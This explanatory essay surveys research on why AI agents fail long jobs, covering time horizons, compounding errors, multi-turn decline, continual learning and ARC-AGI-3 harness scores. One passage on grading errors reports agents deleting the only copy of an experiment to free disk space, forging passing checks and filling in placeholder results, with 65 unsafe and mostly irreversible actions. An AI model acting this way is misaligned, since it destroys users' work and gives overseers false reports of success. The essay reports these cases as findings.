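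Real jobs do not divide into equal steps. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, avoids this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Every other horizon also follows from h under this model. The 80% horizon should be 0.322h, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of h.

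Ord took his data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured or estimated how long people needed for each. Ord fitted a curve with one adjustable parameter to the results for six agents. He judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has two, but did not compare them formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the latter not far from the 19 minutes that Ord's model predicts.

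The constant-failure-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes). A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

### Why a constant failure rate does not fit

METR estimates both horizons from a smooth curve fitted to all of a model's successes and failures, so the 27-minute figure was not measured directly on tasks of that length. But earlier models also showed a wider gap than a constant failure rate predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that these models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with a predicted factor of about three and a factor of almost eleven for Opus 4.5.

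Differences between tasks can produce such a gap by themselves. Suppose a quarter of the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the rest are easier, with a half-life of 500 minutes. The agent will complete 79% of tasks that take 27 minutes and 50% of tasks that take 289 minutes. These are almost exactly METR's figures, even though the failure rate within each task is constant over time. At the longer length, the agent completes two thirds of the easier tasks and practically none of the hard ones, so the 50% average is a poor estimate of its chance of completing any particular job.

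METR's results for people raise the same problem. People completed about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the right figure for 6 hours.) The slower decline may mean that people are better than agents at repairing their mistakes. But METR pooled people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as pooling different tasks does.

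In February 2026, Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on, so that an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like METR's cannot show this, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising failure rates can produce the same curve. Ord reached his conclusion despite mentioning this effect of mixed tasks in a footnote.

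If each task has a constant failure rate, two attempts at the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task of similar difficulty. If failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the two short attempts should do better, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh attempt at a short one. Zhao found clear signs of this in METR's original data for all five leading models, using attempts started at different times. In METR's newer data, the signs were clear for three of five models. They disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had actually timed people.

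This result is tentative. It assumes, among other things, that the first hour of a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task, and METR never tested the same task at two lengths. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports having checked. It remains unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a job goes on. Ord's formula is still a useful baseline, but anyone who needs a job done reliably is better off with a measured 80% horizon than one calculated from the 50% figure.

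### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple compounding formula assumes that a mistake at one step does not make the next step more likely to fail. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very easy task. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gave one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model therefore needed no outside knowledge and did not have to plan the steps itself.

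All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Earlier mistakes could not directly lower this score, because a turn counted as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

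The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. A model trained to predict how a text continues may be more likely to make a mistake when the text already contains many.

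Length also harms some models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which performance fell even when the added text was only blank space. But in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, larger models handled length better than smaller ones, though they were no less affected by their own errors.

Thinking protected models from the effect of their earlier errors. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals helped less. Gemma 3 improved at first but then filled its context window, and the thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made new errors while checking. Removing older turns from the context helped models without thinking, but this suits only tasks in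 which those turns no longer matter.

Thinking also let models take far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues assigned numbers to words and measured the longest list of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

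In most real jobs, a mistake also changes the files or programs the agent is working on. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a command-line terminal or analysed biological data. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. The software and terminal runs had labels marking every step as correct or incorrect.

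| Share of cases (%) | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72 | 19 |

A step was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. That ratio probably overstates how much one error causes another, because a hard task produces wrong steps throughout a run regardless of earlier errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of published evidence, rates the support for the effect as only moderate for this reason. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting the history while keeping the task the same, but they used a much simpler setting. The two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

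*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that deleting mistakes from an agent's context to limit the harm they cause can backfire when their effects remain. For example, if an agent overwrites a file and the harness deletes the record of that action without restoring the file, the agent will carry on as though the original still existed.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

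The average software run in Rahman and colleagues' collection had 28 steps. At an error rate of 3.0% per step, only 43% of runs that long would have no mistakes, so an agent's results depend heavily on what it does after its first mistake. The table shows that after a mistake, agents usually still solved software tasks but rarely recovered in terminal tasks.

In 76% of cases, the software agents' reasoning never acknowledged the first mistake, whereas the terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the software agents' better recovery to feedback. An agent learns that something is wrong when a software test fails, and that the repair worked when the test passes. This explanation is plausible, though the two kinds of task differ in other ways. Across all the runs, agents caught their first mistake without an error message only about one time in seven.

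Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, looked at smaller repairs. They counted a recovery when the agent corrected a particular error, whether or not it completed the task. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Across 1,403 errors, agents repaired 54.8% of those in desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% of those in web tasks. The web figure may be too low, because those recordings had no screenshots, so annotators could have missed some repairs. The web tasks also used a different model, GPT-5.

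Newer models seem to repair more of their errors. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. But repairing only some errors made little difference to whether agents completed a task. They completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those on which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. This is probably partly because easier tasks make both repair and completion more likely.

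After repairing one error, an agent repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the first repair. Another possible explanation is that the agent could already repair errors of that type.

Models also have trouble finding mistakes in someone else's work. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in recorded runs. The best result was 26.8% for software runs and 32.3% for terminal runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion weights, on the labelled runs, and it outperformed the large ones. When it chose among several attempts at the same terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Gains on software repair and biology were only two to three points. It therefore seems that developers can train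 models to find errors separately from training them to do the work.

### Instructions spread over several messages

In ordinary conversation, people often add requirements as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. If the model is told about the melting last, it may already have answered 3 hours and must then abandon its own solution.

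Fifteen models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts at each task were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much larger, so they could usually put the pieces together but did so unreliably. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed missing details, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied on those solutions after new information had made them wrong. This looks much like the effect of earlier errors in the running totals.

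The simulated user was itself a language model, and it always had all the necessary information. Laban and colleagues therefore think real conversations would go worse. They may be right, although a real user can also tell the model that its first answer makes no sense.

Later studies found similar declines in other kinds of conversation:

- *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations in which users clarified, rejected or revised a request with single messages containing the same information. Leading models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow as they got longer.
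- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a decline on questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could search documents. The search method that worked best with complete questions suffered the largest drop.
- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence, because patients' follow-up questions may be harder to answer in their own right.

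This decline is avoidable, however. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested whether personal assistants could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three states of the conversation, while the accuracy of open models fell substantially. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until it had enough information, which raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Much of the problem therefore appears to come from answering too soon. Users can avoid some of it by starting a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

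### Results on whole jobs

Tests of whole jobs combine all these difficulties. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the shorter computer tasks of the original OSWorld with complete professional workflows, in which an agent must move between programs, use specialised software and work with realistic files. The benchmark has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). In June 2026, the headline score was 20.6%, which counts only fully completed workflows. Later scores that give partial credit are not comparable.

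If every workflow took exactly 1.6 hours, a success rate of 20.6% would imply a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes under Ord's formula. METR had already measured horizons of several hours on its own tasks. The calculation is rough, but the gap is too large to be a rounding error. An hour of moving between desktop programs is evidently harder for agents than an hour of the software work METR tests.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept for only 2.5% of the projects. That result is too old to describe the agents of late 2026.

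Research is also difficult because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

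Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on work that approaches their own question differently. But together the results suggest that when an agent can write the code, run the experiments and produce a paper, it fails because it chose the wrong experiments or drew too little from them, not because slips in execution accumulated.

### Long jobs that agents do complete

METR's time horizons have risen rapidly despite these failures. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used an enlarged set of tasks, put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly changes the trend. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

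AI agents directed by one engineer ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Errors at the rates in Rahman and colleagues' runs would have ruined a job of that size many times over if the agents had been unable to find and fix them.

Porting a program gives agents unusually good ways to keep errors from building up. The original program defines almost everything the new one should do. Bun also had a large set of automatic tests, and Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of faulty code. Much of the work divides into files that agents can translate and check separately, so an error in one need not spread to the rest. The engineer could also step in when the agents got stuck. The port shows that long jobs are possible when each part has a reliable check,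 but it is much weaker evidence about jobs without one.

METR's tasks share some of these advantages. Ord points out that a program can score all of them, the agent never has to deal with other agents, and limits on resources are lax. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled in messier settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out relevant information. Most office jobs have at least one of these features. A manager may not find out for months that a plan was bad, and an email that offends a customer doesn't trigger an error message the way faulty code can.

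Checks can also help with planning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes results on TravelPlanner, a test that asks for itineraries that meet many requirements at once. GPT-4 met all the requirements only 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. Adding programs that checked the plans raised the best result to about 65%. These are old models, but the last gain shows how much checks can help. That gain depends on someone having written the requirements in a form that a program can check.

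### Telling a lack of skill from other causes

When an agent fails at a whole job, it may lack skill, but it may also have lacked necessary information or had poor tools, or the grader may have made a mistake.

When an assistant lacks information, its mistakes can easily look like poor judgement. An assistant that books the wrong hotel, for example, may never have seen the company's travel rules. Giving it the rules and running the job again would show whether it can do the work. But a good employee would have asked for the rules, so not asking is still a failure at the job. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of real, often ambiguous requests in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail when they should have asked for it.

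The same model can get different results depending on how it calls tools. On one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, models made the wrong number of tool calls about 78 times on average when they used a dedicated interface, compared with 21 times when they wrote the calls as ordinary text. Rahman and colleagues found the same general pattern of failure under four different harnesses. But the harnesses had mostly run different tasks, so the comparison cannot show how many failures a better harness would prevent.

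OpenAI's audit of a programming benchmark found tests that rejected correct solutions, but grading errors can also hide failures. In one run studied by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Other agents forged a passing check or filled in placeholder results. A success rate based only on the final output counts all these runs as successes. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across their runs, none of which the task had required, and 75% of them were irreversible.

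The research-agent study comes closest to ruling out these causes, because the agents had enough tools and computing time to finish the engineering, and people who knew the subject judged the papers. We cannot tell from OSWorld 2.0's completion rate alone how many failures came from a misplaced click, a poor plan or a faulty grader. To find out, someone would have to read the runs, supply whatever was missing and run the tasks again.

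## Memory and learning on the job

An employee who books the wrong hotel in her first week learns the company's travel rules and probably follows them from then on. After six months, she also knows which clients complain and whose figures need checking, often without being told. A deployed language model normally has the same weights after six months as on its first day, so it can follow a correction only while the correction is in its context window.

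Hendrycks and colleagues count this ability as part of long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. It includes consistently applying someone's rules, preferences and corrections over time without a reminder, and learning a procedure and carrying it out later when someone names it. Developers compensate with long context windows, stored notes, retrieval and periodic retraining, and many products combine them.

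### What the substitutes keep and what they lose

The simplest substitute for long-term memory is to keep everything in the context window, where the model has the exact wording of every earlier instruction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large context windows stand in for the long-term memory that models lack. Developers use working memory, which holds what a task needs at the moment, where people would use lasting storage. This works for an afternoon with one set of files, but it is expensive and does not extend to weeks of experience. If a job produces 50,000 tokens of messages and documents a day, a window of one million tokens will be full after 20 working days.

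A fuller context window can also make a model perform slightly worse, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When the window is full, the harness has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. Dropping text may remove the instructions that started the job, and a summary leaves out whatever seemed unimportant when the model wrote it.

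A model can keep what it learns in one conversation by writing notes, which the harness puts into the context window next time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a method called ACE, in which a model keeps a playbook of lessons and adds or removes entries as it gains experience. An agent using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights worked through chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The playbook raised the agent's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but success on ten-step chains was close to zero with or without it.

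A model that relies on notes loses anything it did not write down, and its notes can preserve the wrong lesson. In another experiment from the same study, a model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. It learned from one year's reports at a time. GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions in response to its mistakes, filled the instructions with generic advice about financial analysis, and accuracy on later years fell.

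With retrieval, the harness searches a store of documents and puts the best matches into the window, so the store can be far larger than the window. *DYNA* (2026), for example, keeps new information in a network of linked facts outside the model. Adding a fact cannot damage the model's existing skills, because its weights never change. But the model receives only what the search finds. A request to book a hotel will probably turn up the travel rules, but a request to invite a client to dinner may not turn up a note from March about his lawsuit against the company, because the two texts have little in common. As with a hidden constraint, someone has to recognise that a fact is relevant before looking for it.

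Periodic retraining does change the weights, so a new version of the model can use more recent general knowledge without looking it up. But the update may come months late, and it is unlikely to include what the model learned in one office. Those lessons are often confidential, and they would be very rare among trillions of words of training text.

### Why experience is hard to put into the weights

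Updating the weights after each day's work might solve these problems, but the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new material. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. It happens because the same weights serve many skills, so a change that improves one can harm another.

*DYNA* lists two older remedies for forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and replay mixes old training examples with the new ones. Replay often requires data that only the model's developer has, so Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for a remedy that needs no old data. A model's final layer has a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the lists for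 tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, without harming what the models learned. Correcting the same lists after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be in place during the update.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and measured how much it forgot. One version trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact in two formats. Another trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the first version answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, and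 the second answered 46%.

Surprisingly, how well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later ones. In a follow-up, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact and then ten more. When it learned the ten from repeated statements, it correctly answered only 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When it learned the ten from varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%.

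Experience at work also provides few examples. A manager may explain a rule once, in a single sentence. O'Neill and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write 24 examples for each fact. This is a practical way to teach a model something stated only once, but the model would also learn any misunderstanding in the examples.

Feedback can also be wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, on facts that had changed in Wikipedia. At one stage, the algorithm raised the model's score on those facts by 6.2 points, the largest gain of any method that updated the weights. But on the share-price task, it made the model less accurate on both past and future years. Share prices move for many reasons besides the contents of an annual report, so sensible predictions often turn out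 wrong. Poor predictions also often turn out right, and the algorithm then strengthens whatever led to them. Much feedback at work has this problem, since the success of a sales pitch, for example, depends on more than how good the pitch was.

Even when an update seems to have worked, it is hard to check what the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer twice, once leniently, accepting any reply that stated the relevant fact, and once strictly, requiring the right conclusion. One question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replied only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passed the lenient test but not the strict one, because it hadn't said that the vessel would melt. The lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher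 after training on varied examples.

A model can also seem to have forgotten a fact while retaining some of what it learned. Training on a fact raised the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating it. In 54 cases, the model learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it, yet a median of 69% of the increase in probability remained. A company that updates its model every night would have to check the old skills as well as the new one, which may mean running thousands of tests after a single correction.

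### How self-distillation works

A model can often do a task after seeing an example in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability to produce training material. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), has the same model act as both student and teacher:

1. The student receives a task, such as choosing the right software tool for a user's request, and writes its own answer.
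2. The teacher receives the same task together with an expert's demonstration. It does not write an answer. At each token of the student's answer, it gives the probabilities it would assign to the next token.
3. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, as a moving average, and the process repeats with new tasks.

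If P(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v, and T(v) is the teacher's, the loss at each position is

loss = Σ T(v) × ln[T(v) / P(v)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives them 90% and 10%, and the student 60% and 40%. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two agree. (Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with P and T exchanged but found that this version worked better.)

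Ordinary imitation trains the model on an expert's demonstrations, which may differ from anything the model would write itself. SDFT trains it on its own answers, so its probabilities mainly have to change where the demonstration makes a difference. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that this should reduce forgetting, because imitation makes a model follow the teacher's path and overwrites old solutions that conflict with it, while self-distillation makes more local changes.

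SDFT depends on having a good teacher. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool in 42% of cases by itself and in 100% with a demonstration. The perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration was an answer to the same task. But the teacher was not simply copying, since Shenfeld and colleagues found valid reasoning in all 50 chains of thought they read. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation. When the researchers trained one model on three tasks in sequence, SDFT preserved its performance on the earlier tasks, while imitation reduced it each time a new task began.

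Other researchers have found more mixed results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods for training Qwen3-8B in turn on tool use, financial questions and biology questions. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But on the Wikipedia facts, its score for facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. The paper tested an adapted version of SDFT that used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so the original might have done better.

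O'Neill and colleagues tested a setup closer to the original, in which the teacher had the new fact in its prompt and the student wrote its own answers. After twenty facts, the student correctly answered 27% to 31% of questions about earlier ones. It answered only 13% when it trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, which supports learning from one's own attempts. But plain imitation of varied examples did better than either, at 46%, so good examples may teach facts better than self-distillation does.

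Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSDFT* that SDFT always trains the student to fully match the teacher's probabilities, however large the change. Their version instead sets a target between the student's and teacher's probabilities at each token. If that target were halfway between them in the earlier example, the student would aim for about 79% on the first token instead of 90%. A second penalty keeps the student close to the model as it was before any training. This version learned the new task better than SDFT in seven of eight comparisons and equally well in the other. On tests of older skills, 73% of its scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the strongest competing method. All these methods still need someone to supply demonstrations, which nobody does for most of what an employee learns in her first six months.

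### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of learning an unfamiliar task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each is supposed to differ from existing video games and from the others. Each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

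Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed at first sight. It says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, not that an average person solves them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The score rewards players who need few actions. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, then

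level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level, and an unfinished level counts as zero. (The foundation's equation applies the limit before squaring, but its text and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, both give a maximum of 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that completes only the first three levels, exactly at the baseline, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each, it gets 10%. Only moves count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

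When the test came out in March 2026, models were scored against the second-best of ten human players, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, the foundation switched to a more typical player and rescored the models, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores come from private games and use the same plain harness for every developer's models.

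Some of this progress may reflect practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, though Anthropic has not explained the gain.

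The low early scores may also have had causes other than slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, keeping the logic as similar as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without instructions, although it had scored below 1% on the original test. Part of its difficulty with the original was therefore probably visual and spatial. However, the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, so they may have been easier.

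### Two scores for the same model

Astra scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness, which OpenAI's models use to manage their memory. The table shows results for different amounts of reasoning, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's context management (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
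| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had investigated the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT, one that keeps the reasoning and one that replaces old text with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

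This difference may mean that software can supply the memory a model lacks. OpenAI's settings contain no information about the games, and people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so deleting the model's thoughts is an odd handicap. With OpenAI's settings, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that are open to every customer. He rules out only harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

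The foundation had good reason to exclude specially designed harnesses, because they contain their designers' strategy, which may not suit a new game. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with such a harness but stayed at 0% on another. The same caution applies to Strands Agents. Its developers claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their software, but they measured that result themselves.

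The other reading is that the software does part of what the test was meant to measure. A player learning an unfamiliar game has to decide what to remember. The standard harness leaves that decision to the model, which must save the information in its visible notes, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed this way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

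In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with a low amount. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness partly measures where a model writes its thinking, as well as how well it chooses what to remember.

Both scores also leave out most of what an employee does. The foundation designed the games so that people could finish one in about 20 minutes, and the model's notes last only for the game it is playing. Astra can evidently learn new rules within a session, but the scores do not show whether it would play its hundredth game any better than its first.

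### Whether notes can replace learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning severely limits how useful models can be. In his view, people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try.

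The reply is that long context windows and good notes will be enough for most jobs. Much of what a new employee learns consists of facts and rules, and models use these well when they are in the prompt. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B scored 91% under lenient grading when its prompt included the invented fact. Notes also have advantages over human memory. A manager can read and correct them, and a thousand copies of the model can use them the same day. Stronger models may also write better notes. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make.

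*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* supports Patel's side, because methods that changed only the prompt were insufficient in most of its tests. For example, when GEPA added changed facts from Wikipedia to Qwen3-8B's instructions, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. But Qwen3-8B is small, and the researchers ran it without reasoning, so it may have been unusually bad at using notes.

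Whether notes are enough probably depends on the job. A travel assistant mostly needs rules that someone can write down, so notes should work well. An editor's sense of which jokes a particular columnist will tolerate is much harder to write down, and Patel's saxophone student lacks that kind of knowledge. An employer could test this for a given job by giving a model six months of real work with notes but no weight updates, and comparing its progress with that of a person who started on the same day.

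## What integrated competence would require

Integrated competence is easier to study as a set of requirements, each with its own test. A six-month trial would show whether a model could do a job, but if the model failed, the trial might not show what it lacked.

### Five requirements

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what a situation demands | Give two versions of a request that differ in one decisive detail | The model recommends the same action for both |
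| Choosing and ordering skills | Set a job whose steps the model can do separately, without listing them | It leaves out a step or does the steps in the wrong order |
| Knowing when it is unsure | Ask for its chance of success before it starts, and let it decline | It accepts jobs that it then fails |
| Monitoring and repairing its work | Plant an error halfway through a job | It builds on the error |
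| Keeping goals over time | State a requirement once and check many tasks later | It no longer follows the requirement |

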